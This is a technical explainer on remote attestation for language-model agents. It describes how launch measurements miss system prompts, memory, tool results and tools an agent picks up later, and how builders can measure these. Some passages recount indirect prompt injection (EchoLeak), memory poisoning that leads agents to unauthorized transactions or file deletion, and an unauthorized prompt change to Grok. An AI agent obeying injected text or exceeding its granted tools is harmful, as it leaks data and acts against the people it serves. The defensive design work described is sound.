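# Gaps between attested launch measurements and an agent's runtime behavior

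## What a launch measurement proves about an agent

Remote attestation is a procedure by which one computer gives another evidence of the software it runs. The procedure predates its use for AI. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) reviews protocols for small connected devices such as household sensors and hospital equipment. In a common pattern it describes, a verifier sends a random challenge, the device computes a digest of its memory together with the challenge, and the verifier checks whether the digest corresponds to a memory state it accepts as valid. Cloud providers now offer machines with remote attestation built into the hardware, and developers have started to run language-model agents on them. These agents are programs that let a language model choose actions, such as searching files, writing to people or placing orders, and then carry those actions out.

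Without attestation, outsiders who deal with such an agent usually have to rely on the operator's word. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that the user of a remote agent cannot see whether the safety filter its developer advertises runs at all. How much attestation helps depends on what the machine measures and when.

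### Hashes, launch measurements and runtime registers

A cryptographic hash function takes data of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, which is 48 bytes for SHA-384, the function Intel uses. Even the smallest change to the input produces an unrelated output, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second input with the same output. Someone who holds the hash of an approved program can therefore check whether a given file is that program. The hash does not show what the program does or whether it does it well.

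A hash that a machine computes of its own software is weak evidence, since a dishonest operator can run one program and send the hash of another. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. It is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter by ordinary means, and the hardware can prove what it loaded there. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, inside a TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Confidential virtual machines suit agents, which tend to need an operating system, libraries and a network connection.

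The launch measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and data that the hardware loads into a TEE when it starts. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes how Intel's processors produce it. The hypervisor, the host software that manages virtual machines, passes the initial memory pages one at a time to the TDX module, an Intel-signed program that the processor isolates from the host. The module hashes each page's address and then its content in 256-byte blocks, and folds every result into a register named MRTD. A final call closes the register so that nothing can extend it. AMD builds its launch digest in much the same way, which it writes in simplified form as LD := Hash(LD || Page || Metadata), where || joins two strings end to end.

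On TDX those first pages hold the virtual firmware, the small program that boots the machine. They do not normally hold the operating system or the agent, so the launch measurement does not normally cover the agent. On AMD hardware a service module, the SVSM, may start before the guest system. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that a single digest then reflects both. The verifier must know the expected measurement of each, and a new version of the module changes the digest even if the guest stays the same.

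On TDX, what comes after the firmware goes into runtime registers, which software can extend after launch but cannot reset without restarting the environment. There are four of them, all zero at the start. The rule for adding a component is

R_new = H(R_old || H(component))

where H is the hash function and R the register. Suppose that two programs, A and B, go into the same register in that order. The register moves from 0 to H(0 || H(A)), and from there to H(H(0 || H(A)) || H(B)). The final value depends on both programs and on their order. Nor can software undo an entry: after an extension with malware, it would have to find a 48-byte value that carries the register back to the approved result, and for SHA-384 nobody knows how to do that. Linux kernel documentation (2025) describes each register as a file. Reading the file returns the current value, and writing 48 bytes to it extends the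 register instead of overwriting it.

Since one register value can stand for hundreds of components, the machine also keeps a log of what it measured, and a verifier recomputes the register from the log. A false entry in the log produces the wrong value. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* applies this to individual files: a modified Linux kernel measures them, extends the register RTMR[2] with the results and stores the log in a separate table. The customary division of the registers, following *Intel TDX Demystified*, is this:

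| Register | Usual content |
|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR[0] | Firmware data and configuration |
| RTMR[1] | Operating-system kernel, initial file system, boot parameters |
| RTMR[2] | Applications |
| RTMR[3] | Reserved |

The measurement of the agent's own program would go into RTMR[2], but only if an earlier component records it there. In a typical case from *tsm* (2025), a series of Linux patches, software extends a register with the measurement of a container image (a packaged application) before running it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) calls this layered attestation, in which each environment must measure the next one before starting it. Every measurement above the firmware depends on this step. The TDX module measures the firmware whatever it contains, but a loader that skips the extend step leaves no record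 of what it started. A verifier who approves a loader's hash therefore also trusts that loader to measure what it loads.

Ortiz (2024), in *tsm*, lists Intel TDX, Arm CCA and RISC-V CoVE as architectures with runtime registers whose values appear in the signed report. AMD's SEV has no such registers in hardware, and Edgeless Systems' *Intel TDX* concludes that achieving the same result in software takes more effort. An SVSM can provide one possible substitute, a virtual TPM, which is a software version of the measuring chip found in many PCs. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes attestation of an entire virtual machine, "including the agent runtime, model weights, and execution context". A builder can come closer to that by measuring more than the hardware does by default.

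### The quote and its report data

A quote is a statement of the measurements, signed with a hardware-rooted key. It also includes the report data, a small field (64 bytes on TDX) whose content the running code chooses. Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* gives the field's typical content as a nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifier uses once. If the nonce appears in the signed quote, the machine must have requested the signature after the verifier generated the nonce, so it cannot be replaying an old quote.

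The report data field can also tie a key to the environment. A server in a TEE can generate a key pair, put the hash of the public key into the field, and use the key pair for its encrypted connections. The client then has evidence that the private key belongs to the environment described in the quote. Without this binding, a compromised machine could forward the client's request to a clean machine and pass off the clean machine's quote as its own. The field's 64 bytes hold only one or two hashes, but one hash can cover several items. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes a product that fills the field with a digest of the relying party's nonce and further data.

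The hardware signs whatever the code supplies, so the meaning of the report data field depends on the code. In the system that Jin and colleagues built, the field holds a hash of the user's input x and the agent's response r. A verifier can accept that these are the genuine input and output because anyone can read the program's source and check that it hashes the right things. If the verifier had never seen the source, it could not tell what the same 64 bytes represented.

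A verifier compares each measurement with a reference value, the hash it expects for an approved component. The component's maker may supply this value, or the verifier may compute it from open source code. Birkholz and colleagues also allow a verifier to accept any value in a set or range. Intel's verification service compares MRTD with a list of known-good values in its appraisal policies.

### The roles, and one exchange from start to finish

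RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, is the attestation architecture of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It supplies the usual names for the parties. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. One organization may be both verifier and relying party. An endorser, typically the hardware's manufacturer, vouches that the attester's hardware can measure and sign as it should. A reference value provider supplies the expected hashes. The owners of the verifier and of the relying party set the policies that each of them applies.

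Evidence can reach a verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier and presents the result to relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. In either model, the result may be only a yes or no. A relying party that receives only a "yes" cannot tell whether the verifier checked the agent's own program or just the firmware, so it should ask for the policy the verifier applied.

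*Intel TDX Demystified* describes a complete exchange on TDX, here with the verifier and the relying party as one:

1. The verifier generates a nonce and sends it to a small attestation program inside the confidential virtual machine.
2. The attestation program requests a report from the TDX module and passes the nonce as report data. The processor adds the versions of its own security components and protects the report with a code whose key never leaves the processor. At this stage only software on the same machine can check the report.
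3. The attestation program passes the report to the Quoting Enclave, an Intel program in a separate TEE on that machine. The Quoting Enclave checks the code and signs the report with its attestation key, which turns the report into a quote.
4. The attestation program sends the quote to the verifier.
5. The verifier looks for the platform's certificate in a local cache.
6. If the cache does not have it, the verifier obtains the certificate from Intel.
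7. The verifier validates the quote. It looks for its nonce, follows the signatures back to Intel's certificate, confirms that Intel has revoked none of the keys and that the platform's security components are up to date, and compares MRTD and the runtime registers with its reference values.

The verifier is responsible for comparing the quote's measurements with reference values. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) explains that Intel's certificates show that a quote came from a genuine Intel platform, and that customers must judge its contents against their own security policy. A quote from a genuine machine running malicious software passes every check except the comparison with reference values.

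If all the checks succeed, they prove that a TEE started with firmware of this hash, and that the runtime registers hold the values the approved software produces when it loads. They also prove that the TEE started on genuine hardware of a particular kind, with particular versions of the vendor's security components, and that code inside it filled in the report data after the verifier generated the nonce. All of this assumes that the hardware's signing keys have not been compromised.

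The evidence concerns what the TEE loaded, and the machine's state can change right after the TEE produces the quote. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) also puts its conclusion in the past tense, stating that the relying party has evidence that the system started with the approved software in a genuine TEE, and that the strength of this evidence depends on the TEE implementation, how current the reference values are, and trust in the hardware vendor. In a virtual machine with many programs, any program with permission can request a report, so the requester need not be the agent. AMD's reports help somewhat because each includes the privilege level of the software that requested it, and after startup only the SVSM can obtain reports at level 0.

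Within these limits, the checks work. Jin and colleagues simulated tampering with their own system by changing a line of the safety filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification detected every change. Creating the signed document took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took about 5. The filter itself was much less reliable, catching 54 percent of the unsafe content in a public set of test conversations. An attestation that the filter ran is still valid when the filter misses unsafe content.

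### The parts of an agent

The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot send a message or place an order by itself. The harness, the ordinary program around it, builds the text that the model receives (the prompt), reads the model's output, calls tools and stores memory. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the harness puts at the start of the prompt, such as "you are a purchasing assistant for this company". Tools are functions, such as a web search or a payment, that the harness can run when the model requests them. The harness presents each tool to the model through a tool definition, which consists of a name, a description and parameters. Retrieval searches a collection of documents for passages, which the harness copies into the prompt. Memory is text that the harness saves in one session and reads back in another.

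Of these, the harness is the easiest to measure because it is the only conventional program, which loads once and then stays much the same. The others are data, or services that may run on someone else's computers, and much of what they contribute reaches the agent after the launch measurement is complete. The model is the clearest example. An operator can run an open-weight model inside the TEE and have the loader hash its weights, but many agents instead reach a model through an API, an interface to a service that another company runs. The TEE then contains only the code that sends the request and receives the answer. An outside provider can also host the document index, a tool often only calls a remote service, and memory usually lives on a disk or in a database that outlasts the virtual machine.

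Jin and colleagues' system shows that a launch measurement may cover little of a working agent. They deployed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run as a chat bot, in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's form of TEE. The hardware measured a wrapper program f, which contains the safety filter's code and stands between the agent and the outside world. The developer's agent s, including its private prompts, loads later as a secret input, and the response to an input x is r = f(x, s). The quote covers f and commits to x and r, but deliberately leaves out s because developers regard their prompts as trade secrets. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, and the model that judged whether content was safe, Llama Guard 3, both ran behind outside APIs, so the hardware measured only the code that calls them. That code can check that it has reached the genuine service, but according to the paper, the verifier must still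 decide whether to trust that service.

*Who Governs the Machine?* describes a different design, a Trusted Agent Platform that places several agents in one confidential virtual machine and binds their digests into a single attested identity. A counterpart therefore needs to know which agents that identity includes and which parts of each.

### A buyer, a supplier and a price list

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy components. The buyer's agent runs in a TDX confidential virtual machine in a cloud provider's data center. Its harness can search the buyer's documents, send messages and place orders, and it keeps notes from one negotiation to the next. The model may run in the same virtual machine or behind an API. The buyer's agent contacts a supplier's agent and asks for a price list that the supplier does not want its competitors or other customers to see.

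Before its agent sends the list, the supplier wants to know that the list will not leak and that the buyer's agent will not place any order above 10,000 euros. In the terms of RFC 9334, the buyer's agent is the attester, and the supplier is both the relying party and the verifier. RFC 9334 describes a use case for each of the supplier's concerns. In one, the holder of confidential data releases it only to a system in an acceptable state. In the other, the operator of critical equipment accepts commands only from requesters that are within policy. The supplier's agent could also attest itself to the buyer, since both ends of a connection can be attester and verifier at once, but in this example evidence goes only from buyer to supplier.

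The order limit applies to one number in one type of action, whereas the prices can leak through any channel the agent has, at any time after the list arrives. Once the harness puts the prices into a prompt, they go to the model, wherever it runs. The model may repeat them in a message or in the arguments of a tool call. The harness may also save them in its notes, where an agent negotiating with a competitor of the supplier could read them a month later.

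The supplier sends a nonce and receives a quote. The signatures lead back to Intel, the nonce matches, and the platform is up to date. MRTD matches the firmware that the supplier expects, and the runtime registers match an operating system and a harness whose source code the supplier's engineers have read. The report data also covers the hash of the key that protects the connection. The supplier's agent is therefore talking to the machine that the quote describes, but the harness on that machine has not yet loaded its system prompt.

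## Listing what can change behavior while the measurement stays the same

When the harness in the buyer's virtual machine loads its system prompt, the measurement registers don't change unless a program extends one of them with the prompt. Without that step, the supplier would see the same measurements whether the prompt told the agent to keep price lists confidential or to forward them to competing suppliers and ask for a better offer.

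### One program, many behaviors

The formula that Jin and colleagues use for their system, r = f(x, s), states the problem compactly. The measurement fixes the program f, but neither the input x nor s, which here stands for everything else the program reads. If s₁ and s₂ are two system prompts, then f(x, s₁) and f(x, s₂) can be entirely different responses to the same message, although the machines that produce them have identical measurements. A verifier who knows only f can conclude only what holds for every member of the set

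R(f) = { f(x, s) : any input x, any s }

For an agent that writes free text, this set is enormous, because a language model can write almost anything its prompt asks for. A quote that commits to x and r, as in Jin and colleagues' system, establishes only what the agent answered on one occasion. It doesn't establish how the same f will answer the next message, or the same message after s changes.

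A publicly visible change of this kind affected Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, in May 2025. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service and about a baseball player's salary. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI attributed the behavior to "an unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed xAI's review process for prompts. The statement mentions no change to the model. The case did not involve attestation, but if Grok had run in a TEE that measured the firmware, the operating system and the harness, and had loaded its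 prompt as data, the measurements would have been the same before and after the change.

This explanation comes from xAI, and outsiders could not check it. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on. In July 2025 Grok posted extremist content. In a statement quoted by Wccftech, xAI blamed an update that it called "independent of the underlying language model". Willison, who blogs about software and language models, noted that a sentence from the prompt blamed for the episode did not appear in the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. A published prompt is not evidence of which prompt a machine is running.

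### The harness as an interpreter

An interpreter is a program that reads and runs another program, called a script. The Python interpreter has the same hash whether its script calculates a payroll or erases a disk, so a verifier who cares about the outcome also needs the script's hash. Similarly, the measured code of a harness with a language model stays the same, while the text in the prompt largely determines which tools the harness runs. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, likewise states that TEEs faithfully execute whatever code they receive and cannot verify that an agent's intent was legitimate.

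An agent's behavior is harder to predict than an interpreter's. A programmer can work out the exact meaning of a script by reading it, but nobody can derive a model's response from its prompt this way. Even a verifier who has every word of s can therefore only estimate f(x, s), usually by running tests.

The other difficulty is that a language model has no built-in division between instructions and data, whereas an interpreter's user decides which file is the script and which files are data. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) points out that tool definitions and user messages are indistinguishable inside the model, since both arrive as sequences of tokens (fragments of words). Text in retrieved data or tool results can therefore act as an instruction, which is called indirect prompt injection. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites the EchoLeak exploit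 of 2025, in which a single malicious email could cause Microsoft's Copilot assistant to send out sensitive data without any action by the user. The paper lists this vulnerability to manipulation through data as one of the differences between agents and ordinary cloud services, whose logic it describes as deterministic code fixed before the service runs. That contrast seems a little too sharp, since configuration files steer ordinary services too, although a programmer has usually decided which data may do so.

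*Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which deals with agents on shared supercomputers, observes that an agent still passes authentication and authorization after a prompt injection because its credentials and permissions are genuine. Its measurements are genuine too. The paper proposes continuously verifying that the agent's actions stay within an authorized boundary.

### When the program does settle the outcome

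f can still rule out some behavior, because R(f) may be very large and yet contain no response of the kind the relying party fears. Suppose the buyer's harness has a single function for placing orders, which rejects any amount above 10,000 euros, and no other code can reach the ordering system. Then no prompt, document or message can make the agent place an order for 10,001 euros. The supplier's engineers can conclude this from the source code and the measurement, without knowing anything about s.

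*PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's memory, develops this reasoning into a formal proof. It models the agent as an arbitrary strategy over its observations, history and random choices, so the guarantees hold for any model, including one that an attacker has fully taken over. The harness controls access to memory and tools but does not inspect the model's reasoning. It treats all tool output, including error messages, as untrusted. A value from an untrusted source can reach a sensitive tool only after a separate check, even if it is identical to a trusted value. Experiments in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) are consistent with this reasoning. A checking program outside the model blocked every forged instruction tested and every tool call outside the permitted scope.

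These results show that a relying party can sometimes ignore the model altogether. But they depend on several conditions, and a verifier should check the source code for each one.

The machine's measurement must include the limit. If the harness reads the figure 10,000 from a settings file after startup, the figure is part of s, and the measurement shows only that some limit exists.

Every action must also pass through the code that applies the limit. Jin and colleagues' wrapper program also mediates any tool calls the agent makes, but they warn that a flaw in the wrapper could let the unmeasured agent bypass the filter, for example by executing commands inside the enclave. They suggest allowing only prompts, not executable code, to be loaded later.

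Finally, the harness must be able to recognize what the relying party is concerned about. It can compare an amount with a limit, but it cannot reliably tell whether a message gives away a price. For example, "We have a better offer from elsewhere" may reveal nothing or a great deal. Even with an order limit, the agent could split one large purchase into several small ones unless the harness also checks the total. *PerMIT* relies on a reviewer to approve certain values, and concedes that a language model in that role can violate the assumption behind the proof. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* also does not solve the problem of a sender using a genuine channel to request something they should not have.

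A harness could protect the price list for every s if it could not send anything out after the list arrived. An agent running in that harness could still compare prices and store a ranking inside the virtual machine, but it could not negotiate. Making f narrower lets its hash prove more, but also limits what the agent can do.

### Taking the inventory

The builder needs to list whatever the program leaves open in order to find the measured boundary, the line between what the attestation evidence covers and what it does not. The harness's source code is the most dependable starting point, because anything that influences the agent has to enter through a file, an environment variable, a network connection, a disk or a request to the host. A diagram of the intended design tends to omit later additions, such as a new settings file. Forough and colleagues divide an agent into perception, planning,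 memory, action and coordination with other agents, and these categories are a convenient way to check the list for large gaps.

For each item, the builder records three things.

1. Who controls it. This means everyone who can change the item without changing the harness, which may include the host, an outside provider or the counterpart itself.
2. When it enters. A loader can hash an item that arrives once at startup. An item that arrives at every turn needs a record each time, or a limit on what it can cause.
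3. Which measurement covers it, by name: MRTD, a particular runtime register, the report data or none.

The third entry is easy to get wrong, but a simple experiment will often correct it. The builder changes the item, restarts the machine if necessary, and compares the new quote with the old one. If the measurements match, the item is outside the boundary. If they differ, the item is inside, but this helps a relying party only if its verifier compares the register that changed with a reference value.

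*Settings and values from the host.* The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system in which WhatsApp runs AI inside TEEs. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the system loaded configuration files containing environment variables after the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have set LD_PRELOAD, a variable that makes Linux load a chosen library into a program as it starts, and so run their own code inside a machine with the approved measurement. This was one of 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. The audit report, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), also says that a malicious hypervisor could inject ACPI tables into the virtual machines. These tables describe the hardware to the operating system and can contain code that the kernel runs. An inventory of only prompts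 and documents would have omitted both problems. The time of day is a milder example, since an agent will behave differently if it believes an offer has expired.

Behind an API, the model's weights can change without notice. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* repeated a fixed attack against particular models at different times, and success rates that had been between 40 and 100 percent varied from one period to another. Signed API responses would only partly help. *AEX* (2026), which proposes them, states that the signatures do not prove which weights produced an answer or that the provider added no hidden prompts or retrieved text. The buyer may know as little about the provider's setup as the provider knows about the buyer's.

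*Memory and retrieved text.* *MemLineage* (2026) describes a typical memory store. The host program writes entries when a user asks, the agent writes others when it judges an observation worth keeping, and a search step copies a selection into the next prompt. It is therefore hard to assign control of the memory to one party. A sentence that a competitor writes to the buyer's agent in March can become a note and enter the prompt for a negotiation with the supplier in May. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports on experiments with ElizaOS, a framework for agents that manage cryptocurrency, in which small corruptions of memory could induce agents to make unauthorized transactions.

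*Tool results and messages.* An authenticated connection shows which service or party sent a text, but it cannot show that the text is correct. Allen and colleagues explain this with the example of a weather site's report. A trusted source, such as a social media platform, may also carry text from untrusted people.

*Randomness.* A model usually chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero it should always pick the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers at this setting and measured the share of character positions at which repeated answers matched. The average ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Low scores probably exaggerate the difference in content, because one extra word near the start shifts every later character. Still, a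 counterpart cannot assume that a second run of the same f, x and s will reproduce the first. Zhou also cites a system that produced identical output on a fixed type of graphics processor, so a builder who hosts the model can remove much of this variation.

Applied to the buyer's agent, with the measurements that the supplier has checked so far, the inventory looks like this:

| Influence | Who controls it | When it enters | Covered by a measurement? |
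|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Buyer, or the API provider | At startup, or with each API call | Only if local and the loader hashes them |
| System prompt | Buyer | After the harness starts | No |
| Settings and environment variables | Buyer; possibly the cloud provider | At boot and when programs start | Boot parameters in RTMR[1]; later files no |
| Tool definitions | Buyer and the operators of remote tools | At startup and at each update of the list | Only those written into the harness |
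| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add to the buyer's files | At each search | No |
| Tool results | Operator of each tool's service | After each call | No |
| Messages | The supplier, its competitors, the buyer's staff | At any time | No |
| Notes from earlier negotiations | The agent, its past counterparts, whoever can write to the disk | When the harness reads them | No |
| Sampling randomness | Buyer or API provider sets the temperature | At each token | No |
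| Time and other host values | Cloud provider | At boot and while running | Firmware configuration in RTMR[0]; the time no |

Which rows of the table matter depends on what the supplier wants to know. If the harness enforces the order limit in its measured code, a supplier checking that limit can ignore almost every row except the settings and host values that could load other code into the machine. If the supplier wants to know whether the price list could leak, every row matters except perhaps the time.

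The rows also affect one another, so testing them one at a time can mislead. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* considers a file assistant with a tool that deletes all files, and an attacker who plants a memory record that falsely claims system authority. Under permissive system prompts, such as one that tells the agent to follow the most authoritative instructions, the forged record could lead the assistant to delete the files. Under restrictive prompts the failure largely disappeared, occurring in 1.76 percent of 7,500 trials across 15 models. A builder who tests the memory store under one prompt therefore learns little about how the agent will behave under another.

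### What an agent can do and what it chooses

Zhou proposes a division that makes such a table easier to act on. The model's identity, tool definitions and permissions form a capability envelope, which determines which actions are possible. Conversation history and user instructions form the runtime context, which determines which actions the agent chooses. The envelope seldom changes, and Zhou argues that any change should require new authorization from a person or an organization. The context changes with every interaction, so reauthorization would be impractical, and Zhou instead asks for records that let others verify and audit what happened.

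A hash of the program doesn't fully cover either part. It misses some of the envelope because many agents now find their tools while they run, through plugin registries or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface by which a harness obtains tools from a server. The harness requests a list of tools and presents whatever the server returns to the model. The same code handles any list, so the hash stays the same when the tools change. In Zhou's example, an agent certified for generating code and running tests acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace and keeps its certificate. Zhou finds the same gap in BAID, a system that proves cryptographically which program an agent runs, and notes that an agent with a valid TEE attestation can also acquire tools undetected. An attacker can also replace a tool's code while keeping its name and version number.

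If the buyer later connects a tool for sharing files with outside partners, the supplier's price list could leak through it while the attestation quote stays the same. Zhou proposes hashing the whole list of tools and denying access when the hash changes.

The division is less clean than Zhou's terms suggest. A tool definition includes a description that the model reads, so rewriting that description influences which actions the agent chooses without changing which are possible. Some tools, such as a command line, are so general that the envelope excludes very little and the agent's behavior depends almost entirely on context. For closed-source tools, Zhou hashes only the public description, which stays the same when the operator changes the service behind it. The division works best for an agent with a short list of narrow tools. The buyer's agent comes fairly close to that, except that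 it can send free-text messages.

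## Measuring prompts, settings and tool definitions before the agent uses them

The system prompt, the settings and the tool definitions are the three inventory items that the buyer already has when it starts the machine. If a measured program hashes each of them before the agent acts, the measurements cover them too. This doesn't work for retrieved documents, tool results and messages, which arrive too late, or for saved memory, which changes too often.

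### The procedure

The builder first chooses a canonical form, a single way of writing each item as bytes. Without one, two settings files with the same content can have different hashes because one lists the currency before the order limit. For a prompt, the canonical form should be the complete text the model receives at the start, after the harness fills in any variables and adds its own formatting. If the loader hashes only a template, anyone who controls the variables can change the prompt without changing the hash.

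The form must also keep items separate. A program that joins files before hashing them gets the same result when a sentence moves from the end of one file to the start of the next. Putting a name and a length in front of each file prevents this. Trail of Bits recorded a similar flaw in WhatsApp's system, where the digests of some private components did not preserve the file structure.

At startup, a loader inside the measured code takes each item through five steps:

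1. It copies the item into the TEE's private memory.
2. It puts the item into canonical form and hashes it.
3. It looks for the hash in a list of approved hashes, and stops the startup if the hash is missing.
4. It extends a runtime register with the hash and adds an entry to the log.
5. It passes exactly those bytes to the harness.

After measuring the last item, the loader extends the register with a fixed end marker and accepts no more items until the machine restarts. A verifier can then distinguish a quote that covers the finished configuration from one that the machine produced partway through loading.

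The copy comes first because the host could otherwise supply one version of a file for hashing and another for use. The extension comes before use because any code in an item could, once running, prevent the loader from recording the item.

Steps 3 and 4 are redundant if the measured code contains a list with only one approved prompt, because the code's measurement already implies that prompt. But every new prompt then requires new code. A builder who expects to revise the prompt can instead put a public key in the code and have the loader accept any prompt with a valid signature. In that case, the register is the only evidence of which signed prompt the machine loaded.

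Finally, the builder publishes the reference value with the items and the rules for the canonical form, so that others can recompute it. The buyer may want to keep some items private, such as a settings file that contains the highest price it will pay. If it publishes only the file's hash, a supplier could hash the file with every plausible price until one matches. Adding a long random value to the file before hashing prevents this. The supplier can then check only that the settings haven't changed, unless it trusts an auditor who has read them.

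### One changed line in the buyer's prompt

Suppose that the buyer's loader uses RTMR[3], which the customary division leaves free, for a prompt P, settings S and tool definitions T. Starting from zero, and leaving out the end marker, the register takes these values:

R₁ = H(0 || H(P))

R₂ = H(R₁ || H(S))

R₃ = H(R₂ || H(T))

Now the buyer changes one line of the prompt, from "Never tell one supplier another supplier's prices" to "You may mention other suppliers' prices to get a better offer". H(P) becomes an unrelated value, so R₁ changes, and R₂ and R₃ change with it, although S and T are the same as before.

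Real SHA-384 values have 96 hexadecimal digits, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the old register value by 7, adds the component's hash, and keeps the last two digits. The hashes are 41 for the original prompt, 23 for the changed prompt, 08 for the settings and 77 for the tool definitions.

| After loading | Original prompt | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 00 | 00 |
| System prompt | 41 | 23 |
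| Settings | 95 | 69 |
| Tool definitions | 42 | 60 |

The supplier expects 42 and finds 60. In the log, the first entry differs and the other two match, so the supplier knows that the prompt changed, though not which line. Unlike SHA-384, the toy rule would let the buyer work out a settings hash that brings the register back to 42.

### The image, the register or the key

A builder can also put the settings in the machine image, the file from which the virtual machine starts. The boot process then measures them with the rest of the image, so the builder needs no separate loader. However, even a one-comma change to the prompt requires building a new image and asking every verifier to accept a new reference value. Anyone who receives the image to inspect it can also read the prompt.

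With a runtime register, the image can stay the same and each item gets its own log entry. The builder must write a loader that others can review, and verifiers must check one more value. AMD hardware has no runtime registers, so the builder needs a substitute there.

The remaining option is to have a key service check the quote and release a key only if the measurements are on its approved list. Without the key, the agent cannot open its disk or log in to the ordering system, so an unapproved prompt disables the agent even if no counterpart checks a quote. But the key service is another party to trust, and a machine that has received a key can keep using it after the service withdraws approval.

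The three methods work well together. For the buyer's agent, the harness and the order limit could go in the image, since they rarely change and matter most to outsiders. The prompt and tool definitions could go through a register, and a key service could check both before releasing the credentials for the ordering system.

### What the WhatsApp audit found

WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI features such as message summaries on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), inside TEEs that are supposed to keep messages secret even from Meta. Trail of Bits reports 12 weeks of effort on its audit, dated August 2025. Below high severity, it found four medium, four low and 12 informational issues. Several of the serious issues concerned data that the machine used without measuring it.

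Configuration files in Meta's system could set the environment variable LD_PRELOAD and so load an insider's code. According to Trail of Bits, Meta now allows only letters, digits and a few symbols in environment variables, and checks for dangerous ones such as LD_PRELOAD. This fix restricts what the variables can do but leaves them unmeasured. It would not suit a system prompt, because a program can recognize a dangerous environment variable, while a harmful prompt consists of the same ordinary words as a harmless one.

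A malicious hypervisor could use the ACPI tables to define fake devices with access to any part of memory. The virtual machine would grant that access as it booted, and an attacker could then read messages or encryption keys. To fix this, Meta wrote a bootloader that checks the tables' signatures, and tampering with the tables now changes the measurement.

The server's attestation report contained no timestamp and no random value from the client, so users could not tell whether the report was current, whatever it measured. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could save its report and connection keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and present the old report to users indefinitely, whereas stolen session keys ordinarily expose only one session. Meta now includes in each report the random number the client sends when opening an encrypted connection. Trail of Bits recommends binding the report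 to a value derived from the handshake transcript, the record of messages that set up the connection.

In a fourth high-severity issue, the client trusted the security patch level that the firmware reported, so compromised old firmware could pass as current. The client now reads the patch level from AMD's signed certificate. The other four issues were attestation checks that any AMD machine could pass, not just Meta's; GPU servers that did not verify the GPU's attestation; weak separation between categories in the public log of approved software; and a machine image that outsiders could not rebuild. The last one directly affects reference values, because outsiders who cannot reproduce the image from source cannot confirm that the published hash belongs to the published code.

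Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 issues and partly resolved four. It left eight low-severity or informational issues open and gave its reasons for each. Trail of Bits believes that negative testing, in which testers supply malicious or malformed inputs, would have caught many of the 28 issues. A builder can test a prompt loader the same way, by giving it an unlisted prompt and checking that startup stops.

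### How Meta covers packages that load later

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), in its October 2026 version, describes a chain of checks that extends to software and data outside the base image. AMD's launch digest covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's command line and a small initial file system. The initial file system contains a hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it. The main file system contains a package loader and an attestation agent, which is an ordinary program, not an AI agent.

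The host places each additional package in a shared folder with a manifest of expected hashes and a transparency proof. The proof is a signature from Cloudflare, an outside company, confirming that it has recorded the package's hash in a log. The package loader checks the package against both the manifest and the proof. When a client connects, the attestation agent bundles the proofs with the client's nonce, then puts the hashes of the bundle and of the connection's public key into the report data. The client's policy specifies which components must appear.

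Meta uses report data where a TDX builder could use a runtime register. Software cannot remove an entry from the register, but report data contains whatever the attestation agent writes, so a client relies on the attestation agent's measured code to include every package.

Meta lists separate log categories for application containers, language models, system prompts and a list of trending topics. Each virtual machine loads its application container once, at boot, and must restart to load a different version. This avoids a time-of-check to time-of-use gap for that container.

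Researchers can obtain the binaries, but Meta keeps the models and system prompts private. A special prompt for one user would need its own log entry, which makes it harder to target someone secretly. An outsider who finds a prompt's hash in the log can't tell what the prompt contains. The log also depends on Cloudflare's honesty, because it is a simple list without the tree of hashes that many transparency logs use to expose later alterations.

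### dstack: a register first, then the keys

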